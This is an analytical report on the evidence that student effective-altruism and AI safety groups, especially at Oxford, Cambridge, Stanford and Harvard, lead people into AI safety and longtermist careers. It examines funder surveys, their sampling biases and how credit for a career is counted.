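# How many AI safety and longtermist careers began in student groups at selective universities: the evidence

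## Student groups and how their effect on careers is counted

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement whose members try to work out, from evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to human extinction. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks, and most who act on that view work on AI, pandemics or other risks to humanity as a whole. Students run EA and AI safety groups at universities around the world. Funders and organisers credit these groups, especially those at a few highly selective universities, with bringing many people into AI safety and longtermist jobs.

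The EA groups that recur in the evidence are those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard. The recurring AI safety groups are the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard (AISST, called the Harvard AI Safety Team or HAIST in older documents), MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) and Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA).

### What a group does in a year

McCurdy worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports university effective altruism (EA) groups. In *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers*, McCurdy advised founders of new EA groups to recruit broadly at the start of term, which might take more than 90% of their organising time for about two weeks. McCurdy advised them to then give most of their attention to the few students who seemed willing to act on the ideas, and to accept that others would leave.

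Recruits go into the introductory fellowship, a free reading and discussion course, although academic fellowships usually come with money or a post. The model in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introductory fellowship guide to running and planning* lasts eight weeks, with about an hour of reading each week and a discussion among four to eight people led by someone more experienced. EA Cambridge runs six weeks in groups of three to seven and adds personal mentoring. MAIA's meetings have about ten students and two facilitators, with dinner provided and no outside work, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*. EA Oxford accepts any undergraduate or postgraduate and expects no prior knowledge, according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute's notice *Effective Altruism Oxford’s Arete Fellowship* (2026). The course is the main source of members for both new and established EA groups,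 according to *Starting an EA uni group is simple and effective*, and MAIA describes its own course in the same way. Some groups now also run it online over the summer. Princeton's EA group had more than 130 sign-ups for summer 2026, according to *College students, you should run a virtual summer EA intro* (2026).

Organisers then meet promising students one to one. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, the fullest public account of a single group's year, reports that the group's leaders together held about four of these meetings a week with newcomers, and argues that most groups hold too few. One of its examples is a student who had dinner with an organiser and was soon helping to run the group. He went on to the Astra Fellowship, a placement programme in Berkeley, and is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

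Retreats bring students together with people who already work in the field. MAIA and AISST hold a joint weekend retreat every semester. Yale's EA group planned a retreat for members who had finished the introductory course, according to Dwight Hall's *Yale Effective Altruism*.

Research inside the group goes less well, at least at Georgia Tech. Organisers there set up and mentored six projects and expect two to produce something publishable. About 40 people joined study groups for a demanding machine-learning curriculum, but only two still work with the organisers, who have dropped the format. MAIA runs the same kind of training outside term, as an in-person bootcamp with teaching assistants.

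For advanced training, student groups mostly refer their members to outside programmes. Organisers often encourage students to apply to MATS, which places newcomers with established AI safety researchers for several months, and SPAR, which does something similar remotely.

### How EA groups and AI safety groups differ

An EA group asks how to do the most good, and its members may end up in global health or animal welfare as easily as in AI, so only some of the careers it changes are longtermist. An AI safety group focuses on one problem and usually offers a technical course and a policy course. According to *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, AISST's technical course covers topics such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), and its policy course covers the pace of AI progress, misuse and audits of AI systems. AISST's members include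 law and policy students as well as technical ones, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Open House Handout* (2025). MAIA gives its members 24-hour access to an office and computing power for research. Stanford AI Alignment's official mission includes moving students into AI safety careers, so a count of careers is a fair test of that group by its own standards.

According to *The Tree of Life*, SAIA grew out of Stanford EA, whose organisers decided on the split in spring 2022. Their dinners on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) drew students they had never met, some of whom had heard of the EA fellowship and chosen not to apply. Members convinced by the arguments lacked the skills to work on the problem, while others felt that Stanford EA had become a group about AI with no room for other causes.

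The split affects counting because a student who joined Stanford EA in 2021 and SAIA a year later can appear in both groups' records. Years later, that student may name either group, or both, when asked what shaped their career.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded many groups of both kinds. Between 2022 and 2024 it spent about $6.8 million supporting individual organisers in more than a hundred places, which its *University Organizer Fellowship* lists, from Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Harvard and MIT to Hanoi and Nairobi. In July 2025 a nonprofit called Kairos took over supporting AI safety organisers, as it announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Kairos covers expenses "from compute to speaker events to pizza" but offers stipends only to graduate students, according to *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*.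 The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) trains new organisers of EA groups through its *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, and the groups can apply to CEA for funding.

### From students reached to cost per career change

Every estimate of what these groups do for careers fills in some part of the same chain. A group reaches a number of students, and some of them stay as members. Some members become entrants, meaning that they take up paid work in AI safety or another longtermist field. A fraction of those entrants, the counterfactual share, would not have entered without the group. Other programmes usually helped as well, so the group can claim only part of the credit. And the whole thing cost money. Leaving credit aside for a moment, the links combine into one formula:

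cost per career change = spending / (members × entry rate × counterfactual share)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group spends $60,000 in a year and has 30 members. A tenth of them enter the field, and half of those entrants would not have done so without the group. The group has then caused 30 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5 career changes, at $40,000 each. If the counterfactual share were a fifth instead of half, each would cost $100,000. Because the entry rate and the counterfactual share are multiplied together, an analyst who sets both three times too high will underestimate the cost per career change by a factor of nine.

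The number of students reached is the easiest link to measure and the least informative about careers. *Joris P's Quick takes* reports that at ten selective universities that received extra support from CEA, applications to the EA introductory fellowship averaged 32 per group in autumn 2024, up from 14 a year earlier. It presents this as one metric among many.

Membership is where the trouble starts, because a group has no natural edge. MAIA admits people who do not study at MIT. Of the roughly 169 people whom Georgia Tech's group accepted into its fellowships in 2025-26, 27 were not students at all, and about 75 took part online. The group reports that more than 15 members went into paid fellowships or full-time roles during the year. What entry rate that implies depends on whom one counts as a member:

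| Who counts as a member | Number | 15 placements as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 359 | 4% |
| Everyone the group accepted | about 169 | 9% |
| Those still attending at the end | about 100 | 15% |
| Active members | 50 to 100 | 15% to 30% |

Each share is the number of entrants divided by the number of members in the same row. The number still attending is an estimate based on the group's rough retention rates, 50% for the technical course and 85% for the policy course. Any row can be used, as long as the number of members and the entry rate both come from it. Multiplying 169 members from one row by the 30% entry rate from another gives 51 entrants, more than three times the number the group reported.

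Not all 15 placements are careers. Georgia Tech's list of destinations includes METR and an alignment team at Meta, but also research grants, training fellowships of a few months and "many SPAR streams". People who took a place this year may well have joined the group in an earlier year, in which case the division compares one year's placements with another year's recruits.

The counterfactual share is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what members would have done without the group. Groups also select for interest. MAIA asks applicants for membership to have finished its introductory course or to have equivalent experience, "such as prior safety research", and someone with prior safety research was already entering the field. Georgia Tech's organisers observe that almost everyone in their group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to stay in AI safety, showed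 an interest early on. They offer this as a reason to invest in keen students, but it is equally a reason to suspect that many of those students would have found another way in.

Rejected applicants could serve as a comparison group. In autumn 2025 the Georgia Tech group turned away about 164 of 244 applicants, and its organisers say that selection is noisy and that they missed several great people because they lacked capacity. Comparing what the rejected and accepted applicants did next would give some evidence of the group's effect, but the retrospective includes no figures for this.

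The formula also treats entry as a yes or a no. Some entrants would have arrived anyway a year or two later, and for them the group's contribution is the time gained, or speed-up. Counting them as full career changes overstates the group's effect, but leaving them out understates it, particularly if the next few years matter more than later ones.

Credit is hard to assign when a career has more than one cause, and most have several. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, gives short accounts of people whose work she thinks highly of. One of them, Adam, had believed from an early age that superintelligent AI would be dangerous but did not expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined HAIST's reading group, made most of his close friends there, and became more worried as language models improved. At a HAIST retreat he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an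 AI safety nonprofit. He then applied to MATS, did the programme at Redwood and has worked there since. If the reading group, the retreat or MATS had been missing, he might be doing something else. If each was necessary, crediting each with a whole career change would count Adam three times. Similarly, a cost estimate that includes the student group's spending but not the cost of his place at MATS is too low for the career as a whole.

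Bergal's account of another person, Aric, shows how loose the connection to a group can be. He knew the people who led Stanford's EA group but never had time to get involved. They later invited him to help build a community at MIT, and he now makes videos for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He would not appear on a membership list for the Stanford group, though it clearly had some influence on his career.

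### Looking back from the field, looking forward from the group

Researchers trace the path from student groups to careers with backward-looking surveys, forward-looking records and models. The surveys ask people already in the field what brought them there. Bergal describes two that Coefficient Giving ran, in 2020 and 2023, each with a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to.

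A survey of this kind can show how many people in the field credit a university group, but not what share of group members entered the field, because it leaves out members who chose other careers, such as banking. Suppose 100 of the 400 people in a field name a group. The survey answers would be the same whether 1,000 students had passed through the groups, an entry rate of one in 10, or 20,000 had, a rate of one in 200.

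In the formula, members times entry rate equals the number of entrants, so anyone who knew the size of the field and had a representative sample of it could estimate entrants without counting members. But the funder's respondents were a selected group of lab employees, staff of key organisations and promising people early in their careers, not a random sample. Even a perfect survey would be only a partial solution, because it would describe the average past group without showing how many students a new group must reach to produce one entrant.

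A count based on surveys of the field would also miss any harm the groups do. CEA's guide warns that a badly run fellowship can put off people who might otherwise have been interested. Those people never enter the field, so the count includes a group's successes but not the people it put off.

Forward-looking records, such as Georgia Tech's, follow everyone who joins a group, so in principle they give an entry rate that accounts for dropouts. In practice, organisers graduate, members lose touch, and a first-year student may take four years or more to reach a first job. Dropouts also distort simpler measurements. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes an organiser's survey of participants' career plans, which 22 people answered at the first session and 16 at the seventh. The answers barely changed, and the organiser doubted that the course had made much difference.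 Even a clear shift would have been hard to interpret, because average enthusiasm rises when the least interested people stop coming, even if nobody changes their mind.

A group's records cannot show what share of the field came through groups. Georgia Tech's records cover its own 15 or so placements, but not the people who entered AI safety that year from a physics doctorate or a software job. Even if every group's records were combined, someone would still have to remove the duplicates and count everyone who entered another way. Published records are also biased towards successful groups and years. Georgia Tech's organisers call theirs an outlier year, and a group that placed nobody has less reason to publish its numbers.

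Models combine surveys and records, and use a judgement where neither gives a number. The counterfactual share is nearly always a judgement, because records do not contain it and survey respondents can only guess at it. A model can still show which guesses matter. In the formula above, raising the counterfactual share from 20% to 80% cuts the cost per career change to a quarter, and counting members more carefully would not narrow that range.

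## Funder surveys of people already in the field

The main retrospective evidence on student groups comes from Open Philanthropy, which funded many of them. It asked people in longtermist work what had shaped their careers, first in autumn 2020 and again in 2023. In the 2023 survey, 82 of 329 respondents (25%) put a university group among their four most important influences, more than named any other influence, as Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The respondents were people who had come to Open Philanthropy's attention in one way or another, not a sample of the whole field, so the meaning of the 25% depends on how they came to its attention.

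### Whom Open Philanthropy asked in 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy ran the first survey between September and November 2020. It was open only to the 242 people Open Philanthropy invited, and 217 of them (just under 90%) responded. Respondents could take $200 for their time or send it to a charity. Open Philanthropy had estimated that the questionnaire would take two hours, but its staff later guessed that three was closer.

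The funder asked well-connected people it trusted in several fields, including technical AI safety, biosecurity and EA community-building, to recommend invitees. Zabel then filtered the recommendations with help from colleagues and a few other advisers. The ideal invitee did longtermist work or wanted to, and the funder or an adviser had high expectations for their career. Those expectations had to have formed or risen considerably since mid-2017. The invitee also had to know EA ideas well enough, or be close enough to someone in the community, that a long and personal questionnaire would not seem strange.

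Advisers judged a person's promise by asking themselves whether, if that person were about to be permanently barred from the field, they would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent it. Open Philanthropy expects that advisers applied this test in quite different ways. It also expects that it missed many people doing valuable work, in some cases because no adviser happened to know them.

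The condition about knowing EA matters most for student groups. The funder was unlikely to invite a researcher who came to AI safety from a machine-learning doctorate and had no contact with the EA community, however good their work. EA groups exist largely to make students familiar with EA, so the funder was partly choosing respondents for knowledge that the groups provide.

The respondents also included people whose longtermist work was growing the EA community. Someone who ran a student group and then made a career of supporting such groups has an obvious reason to name one. Open Philanthropy found that a fair number of respondents had founded or organised the groups they credited, and some of them said organising was part of what drew them in. In all, 155 of the 217 respondents had had some contact with a local group.

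Open Philanthropy also found that 44% of respondents had done their undergraduate degree at one of the 15 selective universities on its list, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey, which was open to anyone in the movement. Open Philanthropy's staff could not say exactly why the two groups differed, but suggested the funder's selectivity, the people it happened to know and its focus on longtermists as possible reasons.

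The funder wanted to learn about recent influences but only partly succeeded. On average, respondents had first heard of EA in 2015. The funder's staff think that two to four years often pass between when a person first hears of these ideas and when an adviser would notice that person. The survey therefore missed many newcomers, while the condition about recent promise excluded many veterans. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, dates most of the recorded influences to 2015 through 2018. Stanford's AI safety group did not split off from the EA group until 2022, and respondents in 2020 named only a few groups devoted to a single topic such as AI safety, so in practice the 2020 results are about EA groups.

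### How an influence earned its score

Respondents first wrote a short account of how they had come to longtermist work. Without being shown any suggestions, they then listed anything since their teenage years that had significantly increased their expected positive impact on the world. Each then picked from that list the four factors that had mattered most.

The instructions asked for factors that lifted respondents above the "default outcome" for people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. This limits what the answers show about causation. A respondent comparing herself with her classmates may well name a student group because she joined one and they did not, even if she would have ended up in the same job without it. The instructions told respondents not to worry about that possibility while brainstorming, and the funder asked about it separately later in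 the questionnaire.

Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four main metrics, the most direct of which is the share of top factors. The 217 respondents made 867 listings (about 20 early testers could list five factors instead of four), and an influence's score is its number of listings divided by 867. When one entry named two things, staff usually gave each half the credit. The question was so open that about 62% of the listings were for things staff did not track individually, such as a supportive family or an open mind.

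A second metric, which the funder called mentions, uses the same open questions. Rose read every response and recorded which people, organisations, works and groups came up anywhere in that part of the survey. An influence's score is the percentage of respondents who mentioned it, so a passing remark about a reading group counts as much as an account of how the group changed someone's life. But there are many more mentions than top factors, so chance affects the scores less.

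For the remaining two metrics, respondents saw a list of 34 influences linked to EA or to neighbouring communities. These were organisations, pieces of content, and meeting places both online and offline. Student groups shared a single row with city groups, under the label "Local EA groups, including student groups". For each row, respondents chose from options running from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot to have positive impact", and the funder converted the answers into impact points:

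- "slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10
- the three matching answers for hindrance cost 1, 3 and 10 points
- respondents could use each of the two most extreme answers on at most three influences
- if someone ticked more than one answer for an influence, the funder took the average, so "slightly hindered" together with "helped" gave (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point.

An influence's result is its share of all the points that respondents awarded:

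share of impact points = sum of (weight × score) for that influence / sum of (weight × score) for all influences

The unweighted version gives every respondent a weight of 1. The weighted version uses the funder's guess at how much good each respondent's career will do, so one person with a weight of 100 counts as much as two people with a weight of 50. One adviser scored all 217 respondents from summaries of their CVs, their plans and colleagues' comments. Other advisers added their own scores where they disagreed, and the funder averaged the results. Most weights were below 100, and a few were much larger.

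In an invented example, weighting the responses cuts a student group's share of the points by about half. One respondent with a weight of 100 gives the group 3 points and 80,000 Hours 10 points. Two others, with weights of 10, each give the group 10 points and 80,000 Hours 1 point. Without weights, the group gets 23 points out of 35, or 66%. With weights, it gets 500 out of 1,520, or 33%.

In the real data, OpenAI did much better on the weighted metrics because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate their employer highly. For most influences, the weighted and unweighted results were fairly close. Open Philanthropy recommends the weighted metrics to readers who trust its judgement of careers, but it describes the weights as guesses and concedes that people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher ones.

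For the last metric, respondents looked back over the 34 rows and chose the three influences that had helped them most.

| Metric | Question | What counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Open | The four largest influences | All 867 listings, including family and temperament |
| Mentions | Open | Any mention, however small | Respondents |
| Impact points | List of 34 | Every rating, from −10 to +10 | Points given to the listed influences and write-ins |
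| Top influences | List of 34 | The three largest influences | Listings of influences linked to EA |

Impact points compare influences linked to EA with one another, so an influence with 8% of the points does not necessarily deserve 8% of the credit for respondents' careers. The points largely leave out parents, teachers and natural curiosity. The share of top factors includes these, and only 45-50% of the factors listed there were clearly related to EA.

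The conversion from words to points is also arbitrary, as Open Philanthropy acknowledges. Ten people a group helped slightly add as much to its score as one person it helped a lot. Readers who distrust reports of small effects, because people like to find a cause for everything in their own life story, will prefer the metrics that count only the largest influences. Open Philanthropy recommends giving all four metrics about equal weight.

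### First by item, last by category

According to Rose, 60-70% of the impact that respondents attributed to the 34 influences went to organisations, 20-30% to books, blogs and other content, and 10-20% to meetup groups and discussion platforms, the category that includes student groups. But Open Philanthropy's results on groups show that respondents to the open question listed EA groups far more often than any of the other 33 influences.

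Both can be true of the same answers, because the percentages compare categories while the ranking compares single items. The "Organisations" category combines many rows, including 80,000 Hours, CEA, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute (a research centre then based at Oxford), while groups had only one row. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 organisations each receive 4% of the credit and groups receive 8%. Groups then receive twice as much credit as any single organisation, but organisations together receive 60%.

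The groups ranked higher because all 66 that respondents had contact with were combined in one row, while each organisation had its own. If the groups had been listed separately, probably none would have come near the top. The combined row is reasonable for a funder choosing between types of programme, but it is little help in deciding whether to support a particular group.

How the funder asked the question also matters, though mainly for the ranking. Groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the weighted versions of the two open metrics, but fourth or seventh on the two metrics that used the list. The clearest sign that the list changed people's answers is that Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when it was listed, and 13th or 15th when respondents had to think of it themselves. Open Philanthropy suggests mostly ignoring its own high ranking, partly because it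 ran the survey and could see who gave which answer.

The funder's staff also looked at 50 respondents in detail. About a fifth of them had named one organisation, work or platform as a top factor on the open question, then preferred a different one they had not named when shown the list. The staff guess that people asked "did this organisation help you?" sometimes answer "do I like this organisation?" instead. A list can also remind people of real effects they had forgotten. For student groups, the open question seems the better guide because people answered it without prompting, although they knew who was asking and roughly why.

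However, groups and platforms came first on the open question with only about 33 listings, or roughly one respondent in seven. About 38% of the 867 listings went to a specific person or to one of the 34 influences, and groups and platforms took roughly 10% of those. Those 33 listings were enough for a clear lead because answers were so scattered that CEA came third on the unweighted count even though fewer than 16 people listed it.

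The impact points suggest a similar scale. No influence received more than 10% of the points that respondents divided among influences linked to EA. Student groups received about three-quarters of the groups' weighted points, and most of the rest went to city and national groups, so student groups received at most about 8% of the total credit. The highest-scoring influences received about 40 times as many points as the lowest-scoring ones. Before the survey, the funder's staff had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts would turn out more than 100 times as important as the rest.

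Some of the credit that groups deserve probably went to other categories. If a respondent made a friend at an EA group dinner and later named that friend, the answer counted towards "specific people". When that category is included, it accounts for about 30% of the credit for the largest influences, three times as much as groups and platforms. Another 11% of all listings were clearly related to EA but too general to place, such as "EA community" or "conversations with EAs". Student groups may have been behind many or few of these.

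### The 2023 survey

In 2023 the funder ran a similar survey with 329 respondents, who again named, without a list, the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. A table in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the most common answers:

| Influence | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
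| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Broad group | 22 | 7% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| SERI MATS (now MATS) | 6 | 2% |

EA Global and EAGx are the EA movement's conferences, Yudkowsky is an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, and MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found EA. The full table has 27 rows, most of them at 4% or less. Each respondent could name up to four influences, so the shares overlap, and adding them would not show how many people came through groups, conferences and careers advice combined.

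The funder's staff sorted the answers into these rows by hand, and Bergal calls the sorting somewhat subjective. The "university group" row combines EA and AI safety groups, and the table does not define "broad group", though the label suggests groups not tied to one university. The top row covers every student group in the world, while MacAskill, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord each have a separate row for their writing. As in 2020, the top row ranks first partly because it is a combined total.

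Bergal also reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation her team was funding. That figure covers the team's whole portfolio, including 80,000 Hours and the conferences.

The share rose from roughly one respondent in seven for 2020 to one in four. This may be real growth, but the two surveys reached different groups and staff sorted the answers differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from the change in method.

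The 2023 results also come with much less detail. The funder published seven posts on the 2020 survey, although it printed only the ten highest scores on each metric to avoid embarrassing organisations that had done badly. Bergal's post on the 2023 survey contains the table, the 60% figure and a short description of the respondents. It omits how many people the funder approached and how many declined, and it counts every respondent equally instead of weighting them by expected impact.

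The notes to the table describe significant limitations. The funder found respondents "in an ad-hoc way", partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, which may have brought to mind programmes it had funded. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data itself, but the post does not include the corrected figures.

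### What the 25% measures

Of the problems in those notes, finding people through capacity-building organisations could affect the headline number most. An organisation that runs courses, conferences or student groups will put forward people it has met, who are more likely than others in the field to have come through a student group. Suppose that only 10% of the people in a field would name a university group, but that they are three times as likely as everyone else to end up in the survey. For every 100 people who would name a group there are 900 who would not, but they appear in the survey in a ratio of 300 to 900, so 25% of respondents name a group.

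Nobody knows whether the true factor is one and a half, three or five, but the 25% is compatible with a much lower share among AI safety researchers as a whole. Not all respondents were researchers. Some worked on policy or capacity-building, and some did not yet work in the field.

Sampling error is a smaller worry than bias. If the 329 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 25% would be about plus or minus five percentage points, and the lead of 16 respondents over 80,000 Hours could easily be due to chance. More respondents would have narrowed that margin, but recruiting them through the same channels would not have reduced the bias.

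People tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat figures like these. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a page that encourages people to take up such work, cites a Coefficient Giving survey, apparently this one, as showing that over 60% of several hundred people "in the field" credited a specific fieldbuilding project. Bergal gives 60%, and her respondents included people who only seemed likely to enter the field. The page also doesn't mention that the sample came partly from fieldbuilding organisations. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the result, since it receives grants from the funder and was the second most common answer in the table.

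Some of the 82 would have entered the field without a group, so the 25% is also not the share of respondents who entered because of one. If half of the 82 would have entered anyway, groups were decisive for 41 of the 329 respondents, or 12%. Half is an arbitrary assumption, and the published table has no data that would support a better one.

Counting only respondents who name a group could also make the 25% too low, because a respondent might owe her career to someone she met through a group and list only that person. There is no good way to tell how much of the upward bias this offsets. The upward bias seems likely to be larger, because it affects who entered the survey at all, while groups go uncredited only when respondents leave out something important about their own lives.

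The largest gap is that surveys of the field miss people who gave up or were put off by a group. Rose describes the 2020 data as primarily about "success stories" and expects it to include at most some of the people who were partly put off by a group.

For all but a few of the 34 influences in the 2020 survey, answers in the "hindered" range made up less than 10% of the points. This low rate of reported harm is weak evidence that groups do little harm, because the funder had chosen the respondents partly for still being involved and doing well.

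The 2020 survey also left out many people who entered the field but whose work had not stood out. Open Philanthropy says it tended not to invite people who had been around since the early days without doing the kind of work that earns a high weight. If a group steered 20 members into longtermist jobs and two of them were outstanding, the data might include only those two. This suits a funder that cares most about exceptional careers, but it makes the survey a poor basis for estimating how many people the groups brought into the field.

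Within these limits, two surveys three years apart found that a substantial minority of respondents, without seeing a list, named a student or local group as one of the main reasons they entered the field. The funder rated these respondents highly, and most already had ties to EA. If groups had no effect on anyone's career, it would be hard to explain why so many people volunteered them, including people who had good reason to name a more prestigious influence, such as a famous book or a well-known employer.

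It is uncertain how far this applies to today's groups, because both surveys are old. Bergal warns that the 2023 table mainly reflects influences from 2020 to 2022. The table lists only six respondents for MATS, which has since become one of the main routes into AI safety research. Bergal also thinks that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter the subject directly. Coefficient Giving appears to have published no later survey, and her post mentions only those of 2020 and 2023. The funder's published data therefore contain almost no information about the AI safety groups that have grown up since 2022, which a new grant in this area would most likely support.

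## How much of the credit goes to a few selective universities

Open Philanthropy has published results for particular universities only from its 2020 survey. Respondents named 66 groups between them, and Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, worked out how the impact points divided among those groups:

| Groups | Share of unweighted points | Share of weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
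| Groups at "top-15" universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |
| Ten highest-scoring groups of any kind | 63% | 73% |

Each figure is a share of the points that went to all groups, including city groups such as EA London and a few single-topic reading groups. The rows overlap, so Oxford's points count towards each of the top three rows.

The funder made its "top-15" list by averaging two world rankings, a method that leaves out small colleges that teach only undergraduates. The University of California, Berkeley, is also not on the list, and adding it would raise the weighted share from 61% to 65%. Harvard's share combines four separate groups, only one of them for undergraduates, so the row for the four universities covers at least seven of the 66 groups.

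Subtracting one row from another shows that the other 11 universities on the funder's list received 12% of the unweighted points and 8% of the weighted ones. University groups off the list received 8% and 15%. On the weighted figures, groups at less highly ranked universities therefore received nearly twice as much credit as groups at those 11. Moving Berkeley onto the list would make the weighted shares nearly equal, at 11% for universities off the list and 12% for those on it outside the leading four. The survey is much stronger evidence that credit is concentrated at four universities than that it is concentrated at selective universities in general.

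The smaller shares depend on very few people. Only 155 respondents had any contact with a group, or a little over two for each group named. If about 150 people rated a group and gave it 5 points on average, the total would be 750 points. The 12% that went to the 11 universities would then be 90 points, the same as nine people answering "helped a lot". Weighting makes this worse, because one respondent with a very high weight can change a whole row. Rose left out the breakdown of top factors by group because the data were too noisy.

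The table's small numbers are less of a concern if, as Open Philanthropy thinks, the kind of people it surveyed are so rare that its respondents were a substantial fraction of them. In that case, the table is a fairly complete record of which groups these people credited. It is still a poor guide to what a similar group would achieve next, because a few different students in 2016 could have changed the results.

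### What the four universities' share comes to overall

Half of the credit for groups is a much smaller share of the credit for everything. Groups and discussion platforms together received 10-20% of the impact that respondents attributed to the 34 influences on the funder's list, and the four universities received 40-55% of the impact from groups. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives the range:

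- 10% × 40% = 4%
- 20% × 55% = 11%

So groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard account for roughly 4-11% of the credit that respondents gave to influences linked to EA.

The range is rough mainly because the 10-20% covers more than groups. It includes online forums, Facebook and the meetups of the rationality community (a neighbouring movement concerned with clear thinking), none of which belong to a university. The two percentages also come from slightly different scores. For the comparison between groups, Rose used the whole questionnaire to decide which group a respondent meant and how much it had helped, and changed the rating in eight of the 155 cases. This changed the totals only a little, so it matters far less than the inclusion of forums, Facebook and meetups.

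The survey's other results suggest that the top of the range is too high. No row on the list received more than 10% of the impact points, so the four universities, with 53% of the groups' row, received at most about 5% of the total. On the open question about the largest influences, groups and platforms together received about 33 listings from 217 respondents. If the four universities had the same share there as in the table, they account for at most about 17 of those listings.

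Seventeen out of 217 is not a trivial number, because the funder had picked all 217 for their promise. But it is far fewer than readers might infer from "half of all impact", and the seventeen had named a group as one of four causes.

### Why the four might lead

The four universities received on average about 11% of the unweighted group points each, and the other 11 on the list about 1% each. That is a ratio of about ten to one, or about eighteen to one on the weighted figures. Better groups could explain the gap, but so could several differences unrelated to how well anyone ran a group.

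Rose raises the age of the groups as a factor. The main EA groups at the four universities had been running much longer than those at some other top universities, where groups started only in 2016 or later. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement, ran the *EA groups survey 2020*, which reached about 95% of known local groups. It recorded 222 groups, with a surge of new ones in 2015 and roughly 30 a year after that. Most of the influences in the funder's survey date from 2015 to 2018, when organisers were still setting up many of these groups.

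A group's age alone can greatly increase its share of the credit. In a hypothetical example, two groups each recruit 30 students every autumn, one since 2012 and the other since 2016, and the same fraction of each intake enters the field. If an adviser takes three years to notice a new person, a survey in autumn 2020 reaches intakes up to 2017, six from the older group and two from the younger, so the older group gets three times the credit. The funder's preference for people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017 would shrink this advantage, because some early recruits would have shown their promise before then. Older groups have also had more organisers, whom the survey counts among the people a group helped.

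The size of the university also matters. Oxford and Cambridge each had about 12,000 undergraduates in 2019, against about 4,500 at MIT. If student groups at Oxford and MIT reach the same fraction of undergraduates, the Oxford group will have more than two and a half times as many members.

The usual explanation for the lead of selective universities is that their students are stronger, would do well in any career and may need little help from a group. The survey allows a rough check. Of the respondents, 61% had studied at a top-15 university, as undergraduates or graduates. If university groups had been equally common and equally helpful everywhere, groups at these universities would have received about 61% of the credit for university groups. They received 88% of it unweighted (56 of 64 points) and 80% weighted (61 of 76). So the make-up of the respondents explains much of the gap between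 these universities and the rest, though not all of it.

Student strength explains much less of the gap within the list. Undergraduates at MIT and Yale are no weaker than those at Oxford, and relative to university size, they appeared among the respondents at about twice the rate of Oxford and Cambridge undergraduates. Harvard's and Stanford's rates were close to those of Oxford and Cambridge. If talent explained the credit, MIT and Yale should have been near the top.

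A group can also do well because of its students, in ways that rankings don't capture. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a man named Gabe describes arriving at Harvard when it had no formal AI safety team and joining seven to 10 people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He later directed the Harvard AI Safety Team and went to work at OpenAI. Any group that grows out of such a circle will look effective, and a university without one will probably have a weaker group however much support the organisers get.

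The effect of money and organiser time is harder to assess because most of the public record dates from after the relevant years. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) reported that its grants for paid organisers had contributed to notable improvements in some groups, including Stanford's, which had been run by dedicated leaders with somewhat limited capacity before it had a full-time organiser. It also said that application rounds for its Cambridge and New York groups had produced three full-time organisers. Salaries that began around 2019 or 2020 cannot explain why someone credited a group they had joined in 2016. Paid organisers may have mattered earlier at some of the four, but the survey results do not include spending.

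For later years, money is a more serious confound. CEA came to give 19 university groups extra help, such as additional calls and pilot programmes. It chose them mainly for their universities' record of producing highly influential graduates, but also gave some weight to each group's record and the quality of its leaders. The 19 included all four of the leading universities, along with Princeton, MIT and Yale. Because CEA chose groups it expected to do well, a comparison of results between universities mixes the effect of the support with the effect of the advantages that led CEA to give it.

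The funder's closer ties to some groups could also inflate those groups' share. Advisers nominated people they knew, and they had closer connections to some universities than to others. Oxford housed both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre for research on how to do the most good, and the funder's staff thought this had probably made Oxford more common among respondents' graduate degrees. Former members of a group in Oxford had more chances to meet someone who could recommend them.

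Even a moderate bias of this kind would change the result considerably. If the four universities' true share of group impact was 30%, and people from their groups were twice as likely as others to be known to an adviser, their share would appear to be 46% (60 out of 130). The reported unweighted figure was 44%. Nobody has measured the bias, so this example shows only that a plausible amount could produce a figure that high.

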